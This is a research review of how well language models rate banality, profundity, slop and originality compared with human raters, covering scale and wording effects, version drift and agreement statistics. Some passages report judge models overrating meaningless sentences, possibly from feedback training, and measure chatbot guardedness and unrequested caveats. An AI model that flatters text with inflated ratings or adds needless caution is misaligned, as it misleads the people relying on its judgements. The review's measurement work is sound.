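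Sunkavalli could make a fairer comparison with English essays that two trained people had scored. Even when three runs were averaged, the best judge model's typical error was smaller than the typical gap between the two people on only one of four sets of essays. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of their 16 judges, at 0.992, but favoured replies in one position, choosing them about 69% of the time even though the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

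Repetition can still improve accuracy when much of the error is random. Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority verdict of three runs on the consistency of summaries, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a typical single run. Setting the temperature to 0, which switches off sampling, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They interpret this as a trade-off between consistent ratings and accuracy, but the drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between their runs, so the evidence for majority voting is stronger than the evidence against temperature 0.

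### When the model is replaced

Companies update and withdraw models, so a researcher who repeats a study a year later may be using a different model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score shifted in every pair. It fell by 133 points out of 1,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. One model became unavailable during the study.

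A researcher could easily mistake shifts of this size for real differences between texts. If they rated newspaper columns from 2025 with one version and columns from 2026 with the next, the later columns might seem much less banal even if the writing had not changed. Researchers can check for this by rating a fixed set of texts with both versions, which requires no human ratings. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100.

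### Changing the scale

If a model rated texts consistently across scales, a text that got a 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 would get about a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with both people and models in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*.

They took texts from six benchmarks, covering the similarity of two sentences, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and replies to open-ended questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B rated the texts on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, rated a sample of 150 texts, 25 from each benchmark. Every student used all three scales, in random order. Students and models could give fractions, so they could answer as finely on the 0–5 scale as on the 0–100 scale.

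Li and colleagues measured agreement with the form of ICC that penalises differences in level.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the twelve people's average | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the six models' average | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Agreement between the two averages | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Average gap between them, as a share of the scale | 11.1% | 12.2% | 11.5% |

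The figures in the first two rows are high partly because they describe averages. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to the 0–5 figures gives a reliability of about 0.65 for one person and 0.74 for one model.

Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale, but only 0.013 higher than on 0–100, which is a very small difference for 150 texts. Agreement was more clearly lower on 0–10, although the models may not be the cause, since their own reliability was highest on that scale. The reliability of the men's average rating fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. The lower agreement on 0–10 may therefore be due as much to how six men used the scale as to the language models. Li and colleagues also reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures each. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight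 comparisons, and 0–10 in none.

Agreement between people and models varied far more by task than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity, 0.891 for moral choices and 0.862 for toxicity, but only 0.582 for summaries, 0.565 for truthfulness and 0.517 for replies to open-ended questions. The overall figure of 0.853 does not show this difference. The 0–5 scale was also not the best for every task. Agreement was highest on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity and on the 0–10 scale for the open-ended replies, though each of these results is based on 25 texts.

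Li and colleagues also checked whether each model rated 5,497 texts consistently across the three scales, after converting all the ratings to a common range. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.949 for toxicity, but 0.740 for open-ended replies, where Llama scored 0.868 and Mistral 0.479. The models ran at temperature 1, so their ratings would have varied somewhat even on the same scale. This variation could explain the large difference between tasks only if it was greater for open-ended replies.

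*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen rating ranges, including unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini rated its own answers on each range, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. On the other ranges, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 range. In a wider set of benchmarks, the share was 19.9% for tasks that call for judgement and 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. Stronger and larger judge models were generally less sensitive to the range.

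Part of this movement may also come from repeating the question. Kim and colleagues used the range from 0.74 to 1.48 in two experiments, and on one benchmark of chatbot replies it moved 28.8% of ratings by more than 10 points in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second. Ordinary ranges moved far fewer ratings than unusual ones. Going from 0–5 to 0–10 moved about 5% of ratings of mathematical answers and 20% of ratings of how well a reply followed instructions, while a range from 6.2 to 7.2 moved more than 80% of all ratings.

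Neither study tested the banality prompt's scale, which runs from 1 to 5 with a label on every point and no fractions. Their results still give a reason not to convert ratings from one scale to another. An average of 3.2 on a 1–5 scale converts arithmetically to 5.5 on a 0–10 scale, but a model that rated the same sentences from 0 to 10 might well give a different average. A study that compares two groups of texts should use the same scale for both.

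### Changing the words

The most troubling result for a study of banality comes from Lu and colleagues, who asked a judge model whether a solution to a practical problem was "conventional" and then whether it was "unconventional". The model's overall preference shifted with the question, and for about 20% of the solutions the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them was wrong.

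The wording may not have caused all of these contradictions. In the same researchers' repetition test, 60% of the cases got mixed judgements over three runs. If those were yes-or-no judgements, two runs would have disagreed on about 40% of cases on average, even with the same wording. The shift in the overall preference is better evidence that wording has an effect, because random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

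A researcher can measure banality on a 1-to-5 scale by asking a model how banal a sentence is, or by asking how original it is and subtracting the rating from 6. Averaging the two results can cancel some errors. Suppose a model rates whatever quality the prompt names one point too high, and a sentence deserves a 3 for both banality and originality. The model rates it 4 on both. Reversing the originality rating gives 2, and the average of 4 and 2 is the correct 3.

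Reversing the question works only to the extent that banality and originality are opposites. "The train leaves at nine" is not original, but few readers would call it trite. Low ratings for both qualities would be correct, yet averaging the two answers would make the sentence look more banal than it is. If the two questions produce different rankings, readers' ratings for both words would help researchers tell whether the model is inconsistent or the words mean different things.

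Rewording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions and checked whether the judge models kept their order from harshest to most lenient. They nearly did in Portuguese, where Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.89, but tau was only 0.56 in English, so a judge that was harsh under one wording could be fairly mild under the other.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the actions of AI agents. It found that small changes in wording, such as removing an instruction to give full marks by default, could shift a judge's agreement with the correct answers by 1 to 5 percentage points. Changes in temperature shifted agreement by no more than 0.6 points. *AgentJudgeBench* treats this as an upper limit on the variation between runs, but overall agreement can stay the same while many individual scores change in opposite directions.

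Repeating a study with several wordings is therefore more informative than repeating one wording many times. Averaging over wordings reduces the errors peculiar to each one, just as averaging over runs reduces random errors. If the conclusion holds under four or five reasonable versions of the prompt, it probably doesn't depend on one particular phrasing.

Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.159 between human and model ratings of the contribution of scientific papers. The model rated each paper from its introduction, and the human scores came from the paper's peer reviewers. The highest correlation for any model was 0.234. Reviewers can draw on a paper's experiments and their knowledge of the field, so these correlations are a poor guide to how well a model would rate the banality of a sentence.

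### Longer and stricter instructions

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested an obvious remedy for unstable ratings from short prompts, which is to give increasingly detailed instructions about the quality to be rated. The most detailed instructions only slightly improved agreement with people, possibly because models can already rate common qualities such as fluency adequately without them. A long definition would be more useful to a researcher who uses "banal" in an unusual sense.

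Lu and colleagues had more success changing the structure of the prompt. When they gave the model criteria for novelty alone, it rarely used 1 or 2 on a five-point scale and sometimes gave nearly every text the same score. It did better when it had to list strengths and weaknesses first and then rate several distinct aspects, such as a plot's logic and its originality.

Stricter instructions mainly change how high the ratings are. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Claude first gave a scientific paper 7 out of 10 overall, then lowered the score to 6, citing the conference's 30% acceptance rate and its call for strictness. But adding such constraints to the prompt did not help the model tell stronger papers from weaker ones.

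Asking a model for stricter ratings can also be the wrong solution. Lu and colleagues had a model rate 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, and counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the human plots and none of the machine-written ones passed, so as a way of telling the two groups apart, the verdicts were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Yet the average ratings were 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the machine-written ones, a difference of about one standard deviation. The ratings did separate the groups to some extent, but hardly any plot reached the cut-off, so harsher ratings would not have improved the verdicts.

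Another way to control the level is to put several texts in one prompt, or to tell the model how many texts should get each number. If the model must use each number from 1 to 5 twice across ten sentences, the average has to be 3, so general leniency can't raise it. This works for ranking sentences within one collection but not for comparing collections, because ten greeting cards and ten poems would both average 3. Even without a fixed distribution, a sentence's rating may depend on the other texts in the prompt. For example, "Life is a journey, so enjoy the ride" looks worse among good poems than among other mottos.

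### Adding rated examples

A few rated examples can show the model what a 2 or a 5 looks like, but the rating is then few-shot, not zero-shot. The evidence on whether examples help is mixed. They brought ratings of profundity closer to people's. However, Lu and colleagues saw no improvement from one or two examples each of creative and uncreative texts, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found that examples made their judges neither more consistent nor more accurate.

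In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), models rated the originality of solutions to science and engineering problems, along with three aspects of originality: how far a solution was from everyday ideas, how uncommon it was and how clever it was. When the prompt included rated examples, the models predicted human originality scores more accurately, but the correlations between originality and the separate aspects also rose, in some cases to 0.99. When the correlation is that high, reporting an aspect such as cleverness alongside originality adds almost no information.

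People who rate several aspects of a text at once tend to let their general impression affect every score, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. Sunkavalli reduced this effect in judge models by asking about each aspect in a separate prompt. Across six inexpensive models, the typical correlation between aspect scores, beyond what the essays' real quality could explain, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A researcher who wants to know whether a sentence is banal rather than badly written should ask the two questions separately and check that the answers differ, especially if the prompt contains examples.

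## Can models tell banal text from profound, original or well-written text?

No published study appears to have compared zero-shot ratings of banality with readers' ratings of the same texts. Researchers have instead tested models on related qualities, such as profundity and originality, which banal text lacks, and "slop", a label readers often apply because text is generic. These results are the nearest evidence, but a model could rate profundity perfectly and still misjudge banality, because text can lack both profundity and originality without being trite, as a timetable announcement can.

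Work on clichés comes closest to answering this question. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used Claude 4.1 Opus to list the clichés in each excerpt of fiction. Because models sometimes list expressions that aren't clichés, two of the researchers checked the lists independently and kept only the expressions that both accepted. This removes false alarms but can't recover clichés that the model missed. A count of clichés is also narrower than a rating of banality. Many readers would find "It is important to spend time with the people you love" trite, although it contains no stock metaphor.

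### Profound, motivational and meaningless sentences

In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 198 people to rate sentences from 1, "not at all profound", to 5, "very profound". The sentences were motivational, mundane or pseudo-profound. The pseudo-profound ones, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us," were grammatical and used impressive words but had no meaning.

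In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave GPT-4 and five smaller models ten mundane, ten motivational and 30 pseudo-profound sentences from that research. They also wrote 60 new pseudo-profound sentences, half of them by swapping words between the old ones. The models rated the new sentences much the same as the old ones, so they were probably not just recalling sentences from a well-known paper.

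People rated the mundane sentences lowest, the pseudo-profound nonsense higher and the motivational sentences highest. GPT-4's ratings followed the same order but were higher for all three types. Its average for the pseudo-profound sentences was above the midpoint of the scale (3.70), while people's average was below it (2.56).

GPT-4 overrated the three types by amounts that did not differ significantly, although two of the groups had only ten sentences each, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Overrating every sentence by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. Four of the other models overrated the nonsense more than the other sentences, or overrated only the nonsense, which is more damaging because it moved the nonsense up relative to text with real content. The sixth model, Tk-Instruct, rated everything too low, including the motivational sentences.

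Telling three such different types of sentence apart is also easier than ranking sentences of one type. The researchers found that, among sentences of the same type, a rating one point higher from the model predicted an average rating only 0.15 of a point higher from people. The model's ratings could therefore be adequate for separating mottos from timetable announcements, but not for finding the most banal motto.

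Herrera-Berg and colleagues tried ten prompts. Asking the models to reason step by step did not bring their ratings closer to people's. Adding a few rated examples lowered GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense to the human level, but did not change its ratings of the mundane and motivational sentences, which were still too high. Its error had been fairly even across the types of sentence, and the examples made it uneven. At least one of the examples was itself pseudo-profound, and GPT-4 may have learned from it to rate that style lower.

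The cause of the leniency is uncertain. A version of Llama 2 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies people prefer, gave higher ratings than the version without this training. That fits the idea that such training makes models too generous, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

The human average of 2.56 also depends on who gave the ratings. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, asked 672 people to rate meaningless AI-generated statements. People with higher IQs tended to rate them as less profound (r = −0.28). GPT-4 would therefore have looked somewhat more or less lenient compared with a different sample of readers.

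GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with people on recent models. The closest is an experiment by Christoph Heilig of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, described in AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026). Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a rainy street and notices a surveillance camera. He rewrote them many times, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, consistently gave higher ratings to nearly nonsensical versions, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void". Turning on the models' reasoning did not stop this, just as step-by-step prompts had not helped GPT-4.

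AFP mentions no human ratings of Heilig's texts, and Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from models. Some readers may prefer the ornate versions to three flat sentences about a man in the rain. If so, the experiment overstates the gap between models and people. It still suggests that a model rating banality may treat elaborate vocabulary as proof that a text is fresh. In a student project at the University of Newcastle, Thomas (2026) examined how models represent 600 statements internally and similarly concluded that they seemed to respond more to abstract vocabulary than to depth.

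According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, most models used to accept nonsensical requests at least half the time, but since late 2025 Anthropic's models have come to challenge them more than 90% of the time. GPT and Gemini models do so less often. Objecting to a nonsensical request is a different skill from giving a meaningless sentence a low rating, so this benchmark doesn't show whether the newest models would still rate pseudo-profound sentences at 3.70.

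### Editors who disagree about slop

Slop is a broader fault than banality. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people with expertise in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers derived seven faults from the answers: thin content, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. A news story with an invented quotation could count as slop without being trite. The faults closest to banality are thin content and two kinds of poor structure, repetition and the use of templates.

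Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. For each text, they first decided whether it was slop and then highlighted the faulty passages. On the 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read, Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, roughly what chance would produce, even though the editors had practised together and discussed the guidelines. They agreed much more about which passages were faulty. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with another editor's.

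GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' guide and classified each text as slop or not, zero-shot. In the table, precision is the share of texts a model labelled slop that the editors had also labelled slop, and recall is the share of the editors' slop texts that the model found.

| Model | Texts it called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
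| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The editors called about 35% of the texts slop, a larger share than the models did, and this difference would have kept kappa low even if the models had chosen well. If the editors had agreed with GPT-5 on all of the 8% of texts that it called slop, the two would have agreed on 74% of texts overall, against 63% expected by chance, for a kappa of only 0.29. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-V3 a maximum of about 0.11. A scale from 1 to 5 might have shown that the models ranked the texts sensibly but set a very high bar for the word "slop". The precision figures make that less likely, because a model that picked texts at random would have had a precision of about 0.35, and none of the three did much better.

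These results still don't prove that models are worse judges of slop than professional editors, or that they are equally good. A program that copied one editor's verdicts exactly would have had a kappa of at most 0.11 with either of the others. Kappa can be zero between two editors who consistently apply different standards, and also between an editor's verdicts and verdicts chosen at random. A firmer result is that the models called far fewer texts slop than the editors did on average.

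Some evidence suggests that the editors' labels contained a pattern that the models missed. The editors agreed with each other more on news articles than on the whole collection. Shaib and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict the slop labels from sentence structure alone. Given one text labelled slop and one that was not, it would score the slop higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had the advantage of learning from the editors' labels, and it may partly have learned to tell news articles from search answers, but it could not have learned anything from purely random labels. In a separate test, a small language model trained on the editors' highlighting found faulty passages with at least twice the precision of GPT-5.

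Models can also do well on a quality that people disagree about, provided that enough people judge each text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used o3-mini, one of the models in the slop study, to detect several kinds of "bullshit", meaning language that shows no regard for truth. Individual people barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18), but the kappa between o3-mini and the majority of people ranged from 0.21 to 0.80, depending on the kind. o3-mini's verdicts matched the majority's in every case where at least 80% of people agreed.

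Averaging makes this possible. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.10, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.25 for the average of three people and 0.69 for the average of twenty. A model can therefore match a large group's average fairly closely while agreeing only weakly with any one member. Three editors are too few to give a reliable average for a quality on which they hardly agree. The perfect score on the clearest cases is less impressive because texts on which nearly everyone agrees are the easiest to judge.

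GPT-5's verdicts depended heavily on the question it was asked. When Shaib and colleagues had it look for one fault at a time in the news articles, it found at least one faulty passage in 80% of them, and the editors did so in 82%. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.83, which the researchers take as a sign that it largely agreed with the editors about which articles had faults. But because so many articles had faults, picking 80% of the articles at random would have given a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.80. GPT-5 also marked 374 passages to the editors' 135, but its marks covered only about 3% of the text the editors had highlighted.

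The figures of 8% and 80% don't contradict each other, because an article can contain a fault without being slop overall, but they are a reason for caution when using a model to estimate how common a fault is. A request to find faults implies that there are some, and both GPT-5 here and Claude in the work on clichés reported more than people would accept. When asked for an overall verdict, GPT-5 rarely judged a text to be slop. A researcher could therefore get a very high or a very low estimate of how much banal writing a newspaper prints, depending on whether the prompt asks for faults or for an overall verdict.

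### Picking out original expressions

Models have done better at finding original phrases. Saakyan and colleagues compared the rarity of 2,783 expressions with 8,618 judgements of them by 26 professional writers. The expressions came from short passages of fiction, about half from *The New Yorker* and half from language models. The writers judged whether each expression made sense, fitted the passage and was novel.

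The researchers then gave passages to GPT-5, two Claude models and two Gemini models, and asked them to extract the novel expressions. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored about 41 after seeing some examples, and zero-shot prompts did nearly as well. A similar number of random phrases of similar length scored 9.6.

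The writers rarely chose the same expressions, which limits the score that even one of them could have reached. About three writers judged each expression, and each writer called about 7% of them novel. If the writers had agreed perfectly, 7% of the expressions would have had at least one mark. The actual share was about 21%, which is what one would expect if no two writers had ever marked the same expression. The correct answers for each passage were the expressions that any of its writers had marked. By a rough calculation, each writer would have found only a third of these, for an F1 score of about 50, even though all of the writer's own marks count as correct. GPT-5's score of 41 is not far below that, and GPT-5 had to find the expressions in running text, while the writers mostly judged expressions that the researchers had highlighted for them.

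The study's agreement statistic overstates how much the writers agreed. It is a form of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, and its value for novelty was 0.78, which means that two writers gave the same verdict 89% of the time. That is barely above the 87% expected by chance, which is high because each writer marked so few expressions.

The models were worse at finding expressions that did not fit their passage. GPT-5's F1 score was 13.5, compared with 2.3 for random phrases. It beat chance by a larger factor here than on novelty, so it did detect something, but a score of 13.5 means that it missed most of the awkward expressions, that most of its picks were wrong, or both. Saakyan and colleagues caution against relying on judge models to identify such problems. The low score matters for judging banality, which is also a fault in writing.

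The researchers also tested whether the expressions GPT-5 picked as novel could predict which passages experts prefer. Three expert writers had compared pairs of passages imitating famous authors, one written by a trained human writer and the other by a language model. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions for its length. GPT-5's picks predicted their choices slightly better than an index based on rare wording, but the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Because every pair contained one human and one machine passage, GPT-5 may also have been picking up signs of human authorship that the experts liked for other reasons.

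Researchers can't predict from these results what rating a model would give. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, GPT-4o-mini rated most solutions to science and engineering problems 2 out of 5 for originality and hardly ever gave a 5. Lu and colleagues' judge also rarely gave film plots high ratings. GPT-4, by contrast, overrated profundity. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's banality ratings will be too low just because models have a reputation for lenient ratings.

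### Ranking marketing ideas

The least encouraging results for originality come from advertising. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 people who work in marketing. In each comparison, a participant read two short texts about the same brand, written by two of 16 language models, and chose the better one. The texts were "insights" (surprising observations in under ten words), "ideas" (campaign concepts in under 50 words) or "wild ideas" (more unconventional concepts, also in under 50 words). The researchers work for Springboards.ai, which makes AI software for advertising agencies.

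They turned the choices into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each competitor a strength θ. The probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is

> 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Three judge models then compared the same pairs in both orders, and a judge's choice counted as a tie if it changed with the order. Each judge used three prompts, one imitating a creative strategist's brief, one rewarding surprise and one balancing creativity against craft. Across three types of text, this gave 27 rank correlations between the judges' rankings and the human one. They ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 were below 0.35. The correlations averaged over the prompts were as follows.

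| Judge | Insights | Ideas | Wild ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Bhat and colleagues conclude that judge models cannot replace expert reviewers in this field. But the figures compare rankings of 16 language models, so they are a poor guide to how well a model rates individual texts. With so few models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7.

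The human ranking was also uncertain. Overall, the strongest model's θ was 0.18 and the weakest's was −0.27. By the formula, this difference of 0.45 means that marketers would prefer the strongest model to the weakest only about 61% of the time. The range was typically even narrower within a single type of text, where the best and worst models' average win rates would differ by about 7 percentage points. Each model took part in roughly 460 comparisons of each type, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 2.3 points. Much of the order in the middle of the human ranking must therefore be luck, so even a perfect judge would not have matched it.

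Chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The judges often put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the marketers as a whole put it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the judges valued o3's clear structure and close attention to the brief. Marketers in the United States also favoured o3.

Judge models would normally match human ratings more closely on the average for each model being rated than on single texts, because averaging reduces random error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found this for traits that people and judge models perceived in chatbots' replies. For single replies, correlations between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and they rose substantially when the ratings were averaged for each chatbot. In the marketing study, the models being rated were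 so evenly matched that there was little difference between their averages to detect.

### Why the results differ

Models did better with novel expressions than with slop or marketing ideas, but the raters' expertise can't be the main reason, because all three studies used professionals. In a further test by Saakyan and colleagues, GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted the general public's preferences less clearly than it had predicted those of expert writers, although the texts also differed.

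Whether a person or a model wrote the text probably matters more. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven judge models with people on short literary texts in Persian. For overall creativity and emotion, the models agreed with people considerably less on machine-written texts than on human-written ones. For attractiveness, agreement was equally unsatisfactory on both. Models may find little to criticise in machine-written text. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the judge gave every machine-written story a perfect score for originality, so the scores couldn't be used to rank the stories. Language models wrote all the marketing ideas, but only about half of the fiction in the study of novel expressions. However, people also wrote many of the texts in the slop study, so origin can't explain the poor results there.

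The same judge can agree with people much more on one task than on another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), one judge model and volunteers from the researchers' lab rated work that people had produced with AI. The rank correlation between the judge and the average of three volunteers was 0.58 for generated images, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. An acronym, like an advertising slogan or a motto, has only a few words to judge, and opinions of it may depend on associations that differ from reader to reader. The marketing results fit this explanation, since the judges did worst on the insights of under ten words.

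The best single explanation for these mixed results may be how much the texts differ from one another. GPT-4 could order mundane, pseudo-profound and motivational sentences, but its ratings were a poor guide to differences within each type. The judge in *Machine Bullshit* was always right when people overwhelmingly agreed with one another. The marketing judges had to rank models that human experts could barely tell apart. A test of banality ratings that mixed greeting cards with the best modern poetry would probably produce a high correlation with human ratings, but the same model might do poorly on greeting cards alone.

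Context also makes originality hard to rate, because the same words can be fresh in one place and stale in another. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) compares ratings of product ideas by people and six language models. Adding background information to a product's description changed each model's creativity ratings less than it changed people's. One of the professional writers found "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative in its story, but the sentence would look ordinary on its own. A model that gives too little weight to context may therefore rate stand-alone sentences, such as mottos, more reliably than sentences taken from a story.

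## For which qualities do model ratings come closest to human ratings?

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the broadest comparisons of model and human ratings. JUDGE-BENCH, the collection assembled for the study, contains 20 data sets with more than 70,000 human-rated items and covers qualities from grammar and toxicity to the success of a recipe. Eleven language models rated the items, where possible with the same instructions as the human raters.

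Two other studies cover fewer qualities in more depth. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares people's ratings of chatbots' traits with those of a panel of three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table shows how closely model and human ratings of single items matched. The last two rows come from the chatbot study, the metaphor rows from Mangiaterra and colleagues, and the rest from JUDGE-BENCH.

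| Quality | Items | Judge model | Statistic | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, average of six qualities | 52 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.78 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a written dialogue | 100 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.69 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | 14,122 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.63 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | 6,588 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.22 |
| Replies in Topical Chat, average of four qualities | 60 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.26 |
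| Comprehensibility of metaphors, English | 48 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.79 |
| Familiarity of metaphors, English | 170 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.61 |
| Familiarity of metaphors, Italian | 469 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.65 |
| Imageability of metaphors, English | 50 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.37 |
| Imageability of metaphors, Italian | 128 | GPT-4o | Spearman | 0.65 |
| Guardedness of chatbot replies | 300 | Panel of three | Pearson | 0.60 |
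| Deference of chatbot replies | 300 | Panel of three | Pearson | 0.14 |

### Why one test doesn't settle the matter

The two translation rows cover the same quality, but GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was almost three times as high on the 2020 data set as on the 2023 one. The data sets differ in their translations, raters and rating scales. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity, while two Mixtral models did best on coherence. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check a judge model against human ratings for each new task. Asking the models to reason first did not reliably improve agreement. Neither did rated examples or reworded prompts, which the researchers tried on three data sets.

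On rating scales, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, but the two kinds of text mostly came from different tasks, so the origin of the text may not be the cause.

The quality in JUDGE-BENCH closest to banality is how engaging a conversational reply is, from dull to interesting. Every model's ratings of it correlated weakly with human ratings. This result is discouraging, but the test was weak because it used two sets of only 60 replies, and in one of them, Topical Chat, the human raters barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08).

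JUDGE-BENCH's estimate of the best possible score hides this problem because it correlates one person's ratings with an average that includes those ratings. The estimate for Topical Chat is 0.56. If three people rated at random, each person's ratings would still correlate at about 0.58 (1/√3) with the average of all three. A model may therefore score far below 0.56 on this data set because the human raters barely agreed with each other.

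### Familiar metaphors

Models had some early success in rating typicality, a quality related to banality. In 2023, GPT-4 rated how typical books were of their genres, and how typical tweets were of their authors' political parties, at least as well as a specialised model trained on hundreds of thousands of documents. A typical crime novel need not be trite, but judging either typicality or triteness requires a sense of what is usual.

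Familiarity is closer still, because it concerns how often people have come across an expression. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings also predicted how quickly people responded in an experiment where they had to decide whether each of 64 Italian metaphors made sense. People were faster with familiar metaphors, and Mangiaterra and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings predicted the response times almost as well as human ratings did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also predicted them when the researchers used the programming interface with the temperature at 0, but not when they used the ChatGPT website.

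The models made larger errors on metaphors that people found very familiar, especially GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three. They rated these metaphors lower than people did, as if any figurative expression must be somewhat unusual. A model with the same bias would underrate the banality of "Life is a journey, so enjoy the ride".

The metaphor results don't show which qualities models rate most like humans do. Comprehensibility (how natural an expression seems) has the highest correlation, but with 48 metaphors the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.88. For imageability (how easy an expression is to picture), GPT-4o did much better in Italian than in English.

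The correlation also depends on which items are rated. For literal and nonsensical English statements, every model's comprehensibility ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.96. If half the statements were of each kind, a judge that could only tell the two kinds apart, and guessed the order within each, would reach a correlation of about 0.75. The models did better, but most of a correlation this high can come from that easy distinction.

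### Single texts and averages

A judge can rank chatbots well even if it rates their individual replies badly. In the chatbot study, people and the panel of judges rated the same 300 replies, about 12 from each of 25 chatbots. Each reply received about three human ratings. The table shows how reliable the people's average ratings were, then how closely people and judges agreed on single replies and on each chatbot's average.

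| Trait | Reliability of people's average (ICC) | People and judges, single replies (ICC) | People and judges, chatbot averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness: caution and refusals | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity: unrequested caveats and extras | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness: adapting to the user | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness: originality and confidence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
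| Deference: withholding its own judgement | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The last two columns use different statistics, but the single-reply correlations for guardedness and deference were also well below those for the averages.

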